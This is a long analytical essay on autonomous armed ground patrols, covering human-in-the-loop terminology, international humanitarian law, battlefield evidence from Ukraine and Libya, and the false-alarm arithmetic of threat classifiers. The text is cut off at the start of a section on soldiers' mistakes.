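# Autonomous armed patrols: threat recognition, self-defence and the return of the human operator

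## What a patrol asks of a machine, and what "off the loop" and "on the loop" mean

On an armed patrol, a force moves through an area to observe it and may have to fight whatever it meets. Armies use patrols to gather information, guard bases and roads, and find enemies who might otherwise approach undetected. The work is mostly dull and occasionally lethal, which is why it interests people who build and buy robots. In *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?*, the US naval officer Jesse Hilliker (2010) lists long surveillance of a fixed place among the jobs that exceed human attention, and manning checkpoints among those that expose people to deadly force. On an autonomous armed patrol, a machine does the moving and watching, and perhaps the shooting as well. Commanders, legal reviewers and legislators who have to judge such a mission need to know whether the machine can tell a threat from a bystander,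 when it may fire, and whether a person who was busy elsewhere can resume supervision once the shooting starts.

### The tasks of a patrol

The U.S. Army manual *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024) defines a patrol as a detachment that a larger unit sends out on a specific mission, operating semi-independently and returning to the main body afterwards. Whatever the mission, the patrol leader has to prepare for possible contact with an enemy. The patrol must also be able to navigate, secure itself, cross dangerous ground, search, and deal with casualties and prisoners. A machine could leave some of these tasks to others, but it would have to move, observe, recognise, decide, defend, report and withdraw.

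In an invented example, an armed ground vehicle circles a supply depot by night on a 12 km route that runs past a village. Nobody is supervising it when it sets out. It has three contacts, which are encounters with a person or object that may be hostile. Contact A is a man with a long object who is walking towards the vehicle from 100 m away. Contact B is an attack drone, first seen at 300 m and closing at 25 m/s, so it will arrive in 12 seconds if it flies straight and the vehicle stands still. Contact C is rifle fire from a farmhouse where a family may live.

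As the vehicle moves and observes, it gathers data of varying quality on the shape, heat, sound and distance of each contact. Recognition means interpreting that data, for instance judging that a long object is a rifle and not a spade. Deciding means choosing whether to fire, warn, wait, call someone or leave, and any error in recognition carries over into that choice. Defence may cover the vehicle alone, or also the depot and the soldiers in it.

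Reporting is much of the reason for the patrol. The U.S. Army classes the guarding of a force or a place under "security operations", whose purpose is to provide early warning and time to react. A depot patrol that reports contact C promptly has done a good part of its job, even if it never fires a shot. The need for information also complicates withdrawal. Driving away from the farmhouse would spare the family and probably the vehicle, but Army doctrine has a security force keep contact with an enemy it has found until the commander of the main force orders otherwise. A robot programmed to retreat from gunfire would deprive that commander of information when he most needs it.

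### Why nobody can list the contacts beforehand

Weapons that fire by themselves are decades old, and most do one job against one kind of target. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980, shoots at missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. The political scientist Michael Horowitz writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that an operator normally controls it directly and switches it to an automatic mode when more threats come in than a human can track. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that searches for air-defence radars and dives into them. According to Hilliker, a human sets the area it will search and the types of target it will attack before launch. In both cases, people limit the target type, the place and the duration before the weapon acts.

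How tightly a weapon's targets are bounded is a matter of degree. Harpy's operators do not know which radar it will hit, but they know that it will hit a radar, and few civilians own one. That restriction provides most of the protection for civilians, and a patrol past a village has no comparable safeguard. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the campaign group's case for banning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, borrows a distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. An automatic machine runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car, while an autonomous one works in open and unstructured surroundings. Human Rights Watch classes the Phalanx as automatic, but the depot vehicle is autonomous under this distinction.

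There are good reasons to doubt that the makers could simply write a longer list of targets. A commander sends a patrol because he does not know what is out there, which makes a complete list hard to write in advance. The people it meets also choose how to behave, and some of them will study what the vehicle reacts to and what it ignores. Context matters too, because a man with a long object means one thing at harvest time and another during a curfew or a minute after shots. Even with only one person in view, ten kinds of object, ten ways of approaching and ten settings make a thousand combinations. Horowitz thinks that US policy leaves more room for autonomy than officials believe, but he still counts an autonomous tank among the hardest systems to build and test, because of the variety of circumstances and targets it could encounter. He expects such a vehicle to have a good deal of human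 oversight and a narrower set of missions.

Mission limits are the bounds on area, duration, target type and permitted force that people set before the machine leaves. Hilliker compares them to the closed doors that keep a floor-cleaning robot in one room. These limits help only partly. On the depot route, they can restrict where and when the vehicle fires, but not at whom unless the commander also narrows the target type. They still leave the possibility of an unforeseen engagement, a use of force whose target, place and time nobody knew when the machine set out. A cautious commander could permit fire only at drones. The vehicle would then be a mobile single-task weapon for contact B, and would only watch and report during contacts A and C. That is a real option, though it gives up much of the purpose of an armed patrol.

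### In, on and off the loop

Writers usually describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle from detecting something to acting on it. "In the loop" means the machine cannot fire until a person approves. The standard example is the Predator and Reaper drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan, where a person made the final decision on each shot. "On the loop" means the machine can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a Phalanx in automatic mode, which a sailor at the console has seconds to override. "Off the loop" (many writers say "out of the loop") means the machine can fire by itself while nobody is supervising, as with a Harpy after launch.

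These terms describe how people operate a weapon, and the same hardware can fit several of them. Hilliker describes a South Korean sentry gun with one mode that requires human consent and another that does not. The U.S. Air Force's 2009 *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems) called for commanders to set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase, and for the humans monitoring a mission to be able to change that level instantly while it was under way. So the depot vehicle can be off the loop at two in the morning and on the loop five minutes later, when it meets the man with the long object and an operator answers its alarm.

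An operator who answers gains a veto, but the machine doesn't need his approval to fire. If he says nothing, the machine may shoot, whereas with an operator in the loop it would hold its fire. So if the operator is slow or confused, or if the radio link drops, the vehicle treats contact A as it would have with nobody there. The military analyst Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, made this point about C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. He said that its operator really has only "veto power", with half a second to override, and that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Psychologists call that reluctance automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

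An operator who wants a say over contact A therefore has to move the vehicle all the way to "in the loop", so that it waits for his approval before acting. But with contact B, waiting uses up some of the 12 seconds.

### Who uses the words, and for what

Engineers used the phrase "in the loop" long before campaigners did. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. "On the loop" came into military planning later. In its 2009 plan, the US Air Force predicted that humans would increasingly move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions.

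Human Rights Watch's report of November 2012 set out the three-way division in a form that others could cite, though the group did not coin the terms. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who disagreed with the group, used one of the terms in the title of their legal reply, *Out of the Loop*. Two days after the report, the US Department of Defense issued a directive that used different terms: "semi-autonomous", "human-supervised autonomous" and "autonomous" weapons. The directive counts human-supervised autonomous weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon.

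Writers use the same terms but apply them differently. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as out of the loop if the supervision is limited enough. DiNapoli reports that the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. James Baker argues in *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020) that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in a paper that the UN's disarmament office published (UNODA, 2017), similarly finds a human in the loop "at the highest level" wherever a commander defines the mission. A US Air Force colonel quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved* said pilots must move "on the loop", meaning that one pilot would run a fleet of largely autonomous drones while a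 human still decided on every strike. A commander sends out the depot vehicle and then leaves it alone, so Rasmussen would consider the human out of the loop, while Baker would still consider the human in it.

Horowitz explains the confusion best. People mix up a tactical loop, which concerns this weapon and this target, with an operational one, which concerns the decision to use force in a mission at all. Someone is always responsible in the operational loop, but very often nobody is in the tactical one, even with ordinary guided missiles, which nobody can call back after launch. The confusion also affects how people read official texts. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) says the Pentagon's directive has a basic requirement that a human be "in the loop" for lethal force. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition,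 replies that the drafters deliberately left those words out.

### The case against the loop

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy and instead analyse the trade-offs between goals and stakeholders. Arkin reports this advice in his UNODA paper and follows it, declining to assign systems to levels. The advice plainly did not catch on, since Human Rights Watch made the three-way division famous four months after the recommendation.

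DiNapoli gives the fullest criticism of these terms. He first argues that it is hard to say where a loop starts and ends. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. He also objects that the terms set no standard for the quality of the human's involvement, so an inattentive person counts as much as an alert one. He also uses C-RAM as an example. A person formally certifies the target, which sounds like being in the loop, but has so little time to do it that some writers call the person out of the loop.

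DiNapoli argues that watching the human in the loop draws attention away from what happens before the weapon is in use, and so from the people who built the loop. His example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew. Civilian investigators then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, and according to one press investigation, nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system faced any known consequences. DiNapoli also objects that the image of a loop puts the machine at the centre and has humans find their place around it.

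For a patrol, the trouble over boundaries largely goes away if "on the loop" and "off the loop" refer only to the decision whether to fire at this contact now. Rasmussen and Baker could then agree about the depot vehicle. The complaint about quality still holds. If we know that an operator was on the loop during contact A, we know that he could in principle have stopped the shot, but not what his screen showed, how many seconds he had, or whether he was also minding five other vehicles. The lesson of the *McCain* also applies, because the engineers who set the threshold at which a long object counts as a rifle did much to determine the outcome of contact A before any operator looked at it.

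The critics disagree on a replacement. DiNapoli wants "meaningful human control" over how targets are chosen and attacked, established at several stages from development to use. Horowitz prefers "human judgment" and notes that the US government has consistently opposed DiNapoli's phrase, arguing that it implies a degree of supervision that many existing weapons lack. The choice matters for a patrol because a commander's judgement before departure could satisfy Horowitz's standard but might well fail DiNapoli's.

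### Three legal rules and three contacts

If the depot is in a war zone, international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to every shot the vehicle fires. The rules on fighting are mainly in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) and, in parallel, in customary law. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), customary law covers both wars between states and civil wars.

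The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objects. Article 48 of the protocol, which the ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 1* reproduces, requires attackers to distinguish these targets from civilians "at all times".

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Whether an attack breaches this rule depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how the attack turned out.

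Under the rule of precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or the harm would be excessive.

Contact A is mostly a problem of distinction, because an enemy fighter is a lawful target and a villager carrying a pole is not, yet the two can look much alike at 100 m in the dark. In contact B there is little doubt that the target is a drone, but falling bullets and wreckage can hit people below, and Human Rights Watch points out that even a successful interception can shower civilians with shrapnel. In contact C only the rifleman has made himself a target. Whoever returns fire has to weigh the family's lives against the advantage of stopping one rifleman, and has to keep watching the house while firing in case a child comes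 to the window.

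## What armed robots do today

Most of the evidence on armed ground robots comes from the war in Ukraine, and nearly all of it comes from interested parties. Ukrainian units, ministries and manufacturers report their own successes, and Russian channels report Ukrainian failures. Headline writers also call robots autonomous when the reported facts show only that no soldier was standing next to them. An operator in a basement may be steering the vehicle and firing its weapon. Most armed ground robots in Ukraine are operated remotely in this way, according to tportal, a Croatian news site that relayed a BBC report in March 2026.

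### Mostly supply runs

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units log each mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and specialists from the state defence-technology body Brave1 verify it, according to ua.news' *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more*. Units earn points for logged missions and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to log every trip they can.

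The ministry's total counts logistics and evacuation, so it does not measure fighting. It also does not separate trips a machine drove itself from trips an operator drove. Farr (2026), in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, draws on a study by the policy researcher Lesia Bidochko and puts logistics and evacuation at about 19 in 20 tasks, even in the units with the most robots.

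### Moving

In October 2026 the Lava regiment, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, sent a supply robot along a 20 km route near Kharkiv. One of the first reports, h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (28 October 2026), gave the regiment's figures: the robot drove 93% of the route by itself, and an operator drove the other 1.4 km. Coverage a month later overstated the robot's autonomy. Mukhina's *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026) claims in its headline that the robot covered almost 20 km "with no one steering", and UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* says it travelled "without human intervention".

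Before the supply robot set out, a different robot drove the route and scanned it with lidar, a laser that measures distances, to produce a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The supply robot followed that model while its cameras picked out the road, the verge and any obstacles. An operator could correct its path and set its speed on particular stretches. InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which summarises an interview with the battalion commander, Andrii Kopach, reports that the operator took over just before some dense vegetation. It adds that, because of difficult terrain and obstacles, the AI can currently manage on average only 20–30% of typical routes, a figure the headlines left out.

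This method suits the depot vehicle's circuit, which is the same 12 km every night, so somebody can scan it in advance. On an ordinary route, if the 20–30% is a share of the distance, an operator would have to drive 8 to 10 km out of 12, so he could hardly be busy elsewhere when the shooting started. Kopach's battalion also expects to lose its machines quickly, usually after three or four missions on active parts of the front. They would last longer at a depot further back, but nightly patrols would still depend on how many vehicles the commander has.

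The manufacturer Tencore says that AI drove its robots on a 17-hour front-line route, the first operation of its kind in the world (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). In an earlier interview, published on 11 November, the company said only that its first combat mission, run that summer, was "maybe" the world's first, and it named no unit. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks the Ukrainians will probably solve ground autonomy at scale. But Noone (2026), who interviewed him for *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, adds that even machines with the latest vision systems struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the armies.

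Autonomous withdrawal is less developed. In March 2026, the Ukrainian firm DevDroid was still developing a function that would let a robot find its own way back after losing contact with its operator, according to tportal.

### Watching, recognising and reporting

An officer of Ukraine's 33rd Mechanised Brigade, who goes by the call sign Afghan, told the BBC that modern ground robots can move, observe and detect an enemy by themselves. This is the clearest statement that fielded robots do any of the detecting alone, but he was speaking generally and gave no figures. In descriptions of actual operations, a person does most of the watching. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) describes an operator who sees the ground through a camera mounted low on the robot and the scene from above through a reconnaissance drone.

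Software that picks out targets dates to the 1970s, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). The survey found that the software's performance fell off rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather, both of which a patrol would meet in a village lane on a wet night.

A remotely controlled robot doesn't need to report what it sees, because its operator is already watching. Nobody is watching through the depot vehicle's cameras, so it would have to judge for itself when to alert someone, for example to a man with a long object but not to a stray dog. Thousands of remotely controlled missions provide no experience of robots making that judgement, because a person made it every time.

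### Fighting by remote control

Late in 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps announced that a single ground robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. "Only the UGV system was present at the position," said Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the corps's robot unit (a UGV is an unmanned ground vehicle). Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, describes the vehicle as remote-controlled and says it was serviced and reloaded every 48 hours. If the corps's account is right, it is good evidence that a remotely operated gun can keep working for weeks. It is weaker evidence that one could patrol, because the robot stayed in one place and its operators had 45 days to become familiar with the view.

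Zinkevych's unit also claims the first capture of prisoners by robots without infantry. In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers put up their hands and followed orders from ground robots and drones whose pilot sat miles away. *'Robots don't bleed'*, a CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, says the claim to be first is hard to corroborate. A person was watching the two men and controlling the weapons pointed at them. An unsupervised machine would have had to recognise the surrender quickly, because the law of war forbids attacking someone who is surrendering.

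Since then, Ukrainian units have used robots to attack. In May 2026 the Lava regiment carried out what LB.ua's *Ударні НРК на фронті* (2026) calls a fully robotic ground operation in Kupiansk, to eliminate a Russian squad dug in inside a house. "Fully robotic" again means that no infantry went in, and the regiment trains operators for its strike robots. Noone describes a similar action north of Dobropillya, in which operators used three aerial drones and two ground vehicles with heavy machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers hiding in small buildings. Both fights are similar in layout to contact C, the rifle fire from the farmhouse, but the Ukrainians had found the enemy before they sent the machines, whereas the depot vehicle first detects the rifleman when he shoots at it.

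The largest attack of this kind apparently failed. At the end of October 2026 the Third Army Corps reportedly sent 28 ground robots towards Russian positions. Eighteen carried pairs of disposable grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival. Defence24 traces these details to a Russian military channel, which said that Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots and that small attack drones stopped them. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack as of 6 November. Axe (2026) concludes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the Russian drones "won this time". In the Ukrainian translation, *Роботи замість піхоти* (2026), he calls it the largest confirmed attack of its type but notes that the Russian video does not show whether any robot got close enough to fire. The accounts also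 disagree on the date and place.

The robots were under remote control, according to *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал. If so, their failure is not evidence for or against autonomy. It is relevant to contact B, the attack drone, because small drones seem to have been enough to stop 28 vehicles in daylight, and the depot vehicle has to survive a drone attack with nobody watching.

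Smaller robot attacks have gone better, at least by Ukrainian accounts. 24 Канал reports that a brigade used three robots in May 2026, one to distract the enemy and another to deliver 300 kg of explosives to a shelter. The outlet also reports that heavy drones now drop ground robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines, and that the robots then advance autonomously towards their assigned targets. This would be a striking achievement given the typical routes Kopach's battalion reports, so it needs stronger evidence than one sentence in a news story.

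### Who decides to fire

Ukrainian commanders say that a person decides whether an armed robot attacks. "The final decision must always be made by a human," Zinkevych told CNN, and he asked how anyone could be sure that an AI would tell friend from foe. Afghan told the BBC the same, citing ethics and international humanitarian law, and said that a robot might misidentify a target or attack a civilian.

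This is believable, even though officers have every reason to say it to foreign reporters, because an operator who has to steer by camera is already at the controls when a target appears. The practice may not last once the robots can drive without him. Kopach's regiment wants one operator to run a group of supply and combat robots simultaneously. In remarks reported by UNIAN, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI makes it possible to automate part of the chain of engagement, and he described the goal as effectiveness, not 100 percent autonomy. Neither man announced that robots would fire without a human command, but Tsvok's goal of effectiveness would not rule it out.

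### Sentry guns and Russian vehicles

This question arose earlier with fixed guns. South Korea has placed armed sentry robots along its border with North Korea, and Israel has placed them along the edge of Gaza. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that the robots' sensors detected people and soldiers at a distant post decided whether to fire. The South Korean gun also had an automatic mode, which Hilliker mentions. Boulanin and Verbruggen list robotic sentry weapons among systems capable of autonomous engagement. They found that weapons able to select and attack targets on their own were mostly defensive. People supervised these weapons and intended them to fire by themselves only when there was too little time for a human to respond.

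That reason applies to an incoming rocket and hardly ever to a man on foot. Guarding with a sentry gun is also easier than patrolling, because the gun covers one strip of ground that its owners have studied and usually closed to civilians. Ukraine's Air Force said in October 2026 that it uses AI in automated turrets (Костенко, 2026, *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект*). A turret can be called automated if software finds and tracks the target, even when a person still approves the shot.

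Russia also has ground robots. tportal mentions the Kurier, which Russian media say can carry a flamethrower or a heavy machine gun and operate autonomously for up to five hours. In Russian technical usage, "autonomous" often refers to endurance, so the claim may be about battery life. Another model, the Lyagushka ("frog"), carries explosives to Ukrainian positions and blows up there. The best-known Russian failure is the Uran-9, a remotely controlled armoured vehicle. After trials in Syria, Russian military researchers reported in 2018 that its operators had repeatedly lost contact with it.

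### At sea, in the air, and in Libya

Kirichenko reports that Ukrainian naval drones have sunk or damaged more than a dozen Russian warships, and that some carrying missiles have shot down helicopters, but he does not claim that the drones chose their own targets. Some aerial weapons are more autonomous. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of only one type of offensive weapon that found and attacked targets on its own, the loitering weapon, such as the Harpy. According to Noone, full autonomy is now increasingly common among both sides' aerial drones in Ukraine. A Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко is headlined *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"). According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the military analyst Rob Lee says that Russia already strikes Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv with AI-equipped drones,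 and that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. But these are attack missions. Someone launches the drone to destroy a target, so unlike an armed patrol, it does not have to keep judging whether there is anything to attack.

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to the Libyan government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters the year before. The panel named drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter, and said that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case by Rešlová, reprints the passage beside an analysis by the journalist James Vincent, who points out that the panel never states outright that the machines killed anyone without human supervision.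 Nobody has established that the Kargu-2s were in their autonomous mode during the attacks, or that they caused particular casualties in an offensive that also involved heavy artillery. People nonetheless often cite Libya as the place where a machine first hunted humans by itself.

### What is proven and what is only claimed

The table lists the patrol's tasks in order and covers ground vehicles unless otherwise noted. "Proven" here means that many accounts agree, including some from people who do not sell these machines.

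| Task | How fielded machines do it | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | An operator drives; on routes scanned beforehand, the machine drives long stretches alone | Remote driving proven; 93% of one 20 km route claimed by the unit, 20–30% of typical routes |
| Observing | An operator watches through the robot's camera, often with a drone overhead | Remote observation proven; detection by the machine alone claimed by one officer |
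| Recognising | An operator identifies the target; on some aerial drones, software does | Autonomous recognition in use in the air, with many errors according to Lee |
| Deciding to fire | An operator, by remote control | Consistent statements by commanders; no confirmed exception on the ground |
| Defending | An operator fires the gun; some fixed defensive weapons fire alone under supervision | Remote defence of a position claimed for 45 days; supervised automatic fire proven for single-task weapons |
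| Reporting | The operator sees the live picture | Proven under remote control; no case of a patrol robot choosing what to report |
| Withdrawing | An operator drives the robot back | Automatic return still in development in March 2026 |

None of these cases shows an autonomous armed patrol, let alone one in an unforeseen engagement. The Lava robot drove itself, but it was carrying supplies. The gun that held its position for 45 days may well have faced attackers nobody had predicted, but an operator was there to deal with them. In the assaults, people chose the target and then steered the robots towards it. The aerial drones come closest to acting alone, but they do only one part of the job.

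Some armed robots could already be operating autonomously in secret. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, whom Vincent quotes, observes that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in autonomous use as under manual control. The same would be true of a ground robot with a machine gun. But the manufacturers do not say they already sell autonomous patrol robots. The BBC report relayed by tportal describes, as a future prospect, a robot that travels to a place by itself, watches the area, attacks an enemy and returns to base after a set time.

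## Telling a threat from a harmless person

A soldier who looks at the man in contact A and thinks "rifle" has performed several tasks at once without noticing, but a machine's designers have to provide for each one separately. The machine must detect that something is there, classify it, and track it while it moves. Somebody then has to infer the person's legal status and intentions, which no sensor measures. A machine can be excellent at finding and following people and still be little help with either inference.

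### From a warm shape to an enemy

Detection is the easiest step. A thermal camera shows a warm body in complete darkness, radar registers movement, and microphones pick up a shot. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, reported that researchers had been using robots to detect gunshots for many years and had several ways of finding people in camera images. They thought the main remaining problem was finding enough of the people while keeping false alarms acceptably low. Sensors and software have improved since then, but limiting false alarms is still the hard part.

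Classification means attaching a label, such as "person" or "rifle". The software learns its labels from example images, so it does best with things that resemble the examples. A simple classifier must also choose from a fixed list. If the training images don't include the local type of hay rake, the classifier will still label the rake, and the closest match may be "rifle".

Tracking joins separate sightings into the history of one person or object. It works well against a clear sky. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, which automatically detects and tracks drones and aims a gun at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Tracking is harder in a village lane. If two men walk behind a wall and one comes out, the software may attach the other man's history to him. This mistake can be fatal, because a civilian's protection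 can depend on what he is doing at that moment.

Legally, a civilian is anyone who is not a combatant, as the campaign group Article 36 explains in *Targeting people* (2019). Noel Sharkey, whom the legal scholars Trabucco and Heller quote in *Beyond the Ban*, objects that programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could translate into code. A camera can detect a uniform or a weapon, which is evidence of status, but many people near a depot will have neither.

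Software can infer something about intent from movement, at least in the air. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes three classifiers that were only moderately good on their own. A new method of combining their outputs misclassified 251 samples from a bomber's flight paths, down from 475. This approach suits aircraft because an aircraft's speed and turning circle narrow down what type it could be. People on foot, however, mostly walk at the same speed, and a man who means to attack the vehicle may take the same path as one going home.

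### What the tests of classifiers show

Two recent studies tested image classifiers on military vehicles, which are larger than people and come in fewer shapes. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with descriptions, on partly hidden vehicles. Models that weigh the whole image at once performed better with scattered obstructions than models that build up from small patches. Larger models also performed better, though size alone did not remove their weakness against fine-grained obstructions.

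The researchers then adapted models to military images, which raised accuracy on clear pictures but made the models less robust when something blocked the view, particularly when they adjusted only the part that assigns the final label. They concluded that one cannot infer robustness from accuracy on clear images. A manufacturer is likely to quote accuracy on clear images, so a legal reviewer should ask for accuracy on partly blocked ones, since a man on a village path at night is usually partly hidden.

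In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), researchers degraded and partly covered images at four levels of severity, from 20 to 80%, to find the conditions in which a classifier fails systematically. One of their classifiers, trained only briefly, named the breed of dog correctly in 90% of test images. That result doesn't show how well a classifier would recognise rifles. But a patrol vehicle needs the same search for systematic failure, because its mistakes will probably fall repeatedly on the same kinds of harmless people, such as a man with an unusual rake or everyone who carries an umbrella in the rain.

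An ordinary camera loses colour and detail in the dark. A thermal camera still shows the person but may not reveal what they are carrying, since a cold rifle and a cold spade can both appear as a dark bar across a warm chest. Deception is a worse problem, because an adversary is looking for ways to make the system fail. Young and Kott warned that an intelligent adversary could easily fool simple acoustic sensors. Human soldiers face deception too. As Schmitt and Thurnher pointed out in *Out of the Loop*, weaker enemies have posed as civilians for centuries to avoid attack. But a sentry who has been fooled may learn from it by the next night, while a trick that works on one vehicle will work on every vehicle with the same software until somebody updates it.

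Trabucco and Heller's best example of detecting weapons carried by people is PatScan, a security system for doorways and turnstiles that reportedly identifies the type of weapon with nearly 95% accuracy. People pass through a turnstile one at a time, at close range and from a known direction, whereas the depot vehicle would be viewing contact A from 100 m away in the dark. A commander also cannot tell from the 95% figure how many of the alarms will be false.

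### Twenty-five alarms, five of them right

Suppose that over some weeks the depot vehicle meets 1,000 people, 5 of whom are hostile. Its classifier catches 95% of the hostile people and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average it will flag 4.75 of the 5 hostile people and 19.9 of the 995 harmless people, so about 19% of its roughly 25 alarms will be correct.

Such a classifier's alarms are right far less often than many people expect. Harmless people outnumber hostile ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate among harmless people produces more alarms than a high success rate among hostile ones. If h is the share of people who are hostile, c the share of hostile people the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are right is hc / (hc + (1 − h)f).

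The table keeps the catch rate at 95% and varies the other two numbers.

| Harmless people wrongly flagged | 1 hostile in 1,000 | 5 hostile in 1,000 | 50 hostile in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% of alarms right | 9% | 50% |
| 2% | 5% | 19% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 83% | 98% |

Catching more attackers barely changes the share of alarms that are right, which would be only 20% even if the classifier caught all five. Flagging fewer harmless people raises that share much more. Engineers can usually achieve this by requiring stronger evidence before an alarm, but the classifier then misses more attackers. If a stricter setting flagged only 0.1% of harmless people and caught 60% of attackers, three in four alarms would be right, but two of the five attackers would reach the depot without triggering an alarm.

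The reliability of an alarm depends as much on the proportion of people in the area who are hostile as on the quality of the software. The commander does not know that proportion, and it can change overnight. If the villagers hear of an attack and leave, most of the people still walking about may be fighters, and an alarm from the same classifier would then be much stronger evidence that someone is hostile.

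A second look with the same camera and software tends to repeat the errors of the first, because a rake that resembles a rifle will still resemble one two seconds later. If the errors were independent, and the vehicle raised an alarm only when both looks agreed, it would wrongly flag 0.04% of harmless people, and 92% of its alarms would be right. A view from another angle or a different kind of sensor helps more than repeating the same look.

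Whether 19% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Waking an operator 25 times in several weeks is a small burden for early warning of nearly every attack. But if each alarm fires the gun, the vehicle will shoot about 20 harmless people to hit 5 enemies.

### Winter's argument about judgement

In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020), Elliot Winter, a law lecturer at Newcastle University, argues that using autonomous weapons with the technology of 2020 would be unlawful. He writes that distinction requires advanced observation and recognition as well as judgement based on situational awareness. He accepts that machines may now observe and recognise better than humans do, but argues that their capacity for judgement remains significantly more limited.

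Winter probably concedes too much on recognition. The successes he cites include PatScan and software that screens mammograms, but patients don't try to deceive the screening software, as an attacker might. His point about judgement is stronger. A man kneeling beside the patrol route at night with tools and a length of pipe may be burying a bomb or mending the water supply. A sharper image would not settle the question, but a soldier who heard that morning that the village pump had failed will lean towards the second explanation. The briefing paper *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, written for a UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, supports Winter here, stating that military rules, unlike rules in the algorithmic sense, always require interpretation in relation to a specific situation.

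Software has improved since 2020, and a current image model can describe the kneeling man in a sentence and list innocent explanations, but it still needs to be told about the pump. Young and Kott described how hard it is to pass a human's understanding to robots, giving the example of telling them to watch a shed that is not yet on their map. Language models make such instructions easier to give, but the commander would have to guess before departure which local facts will matter.

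Winter now argues for human supervision throughout an operation, partly because of the risk of bias. In his commentary for JURIST, he cites a warning that the State of Palestine gave to UN experts in 2023, that a system may associate all males of military age with combatants. His position would rule out a patrol that sets off with nobody watching.

### Soldiers make mistakes too

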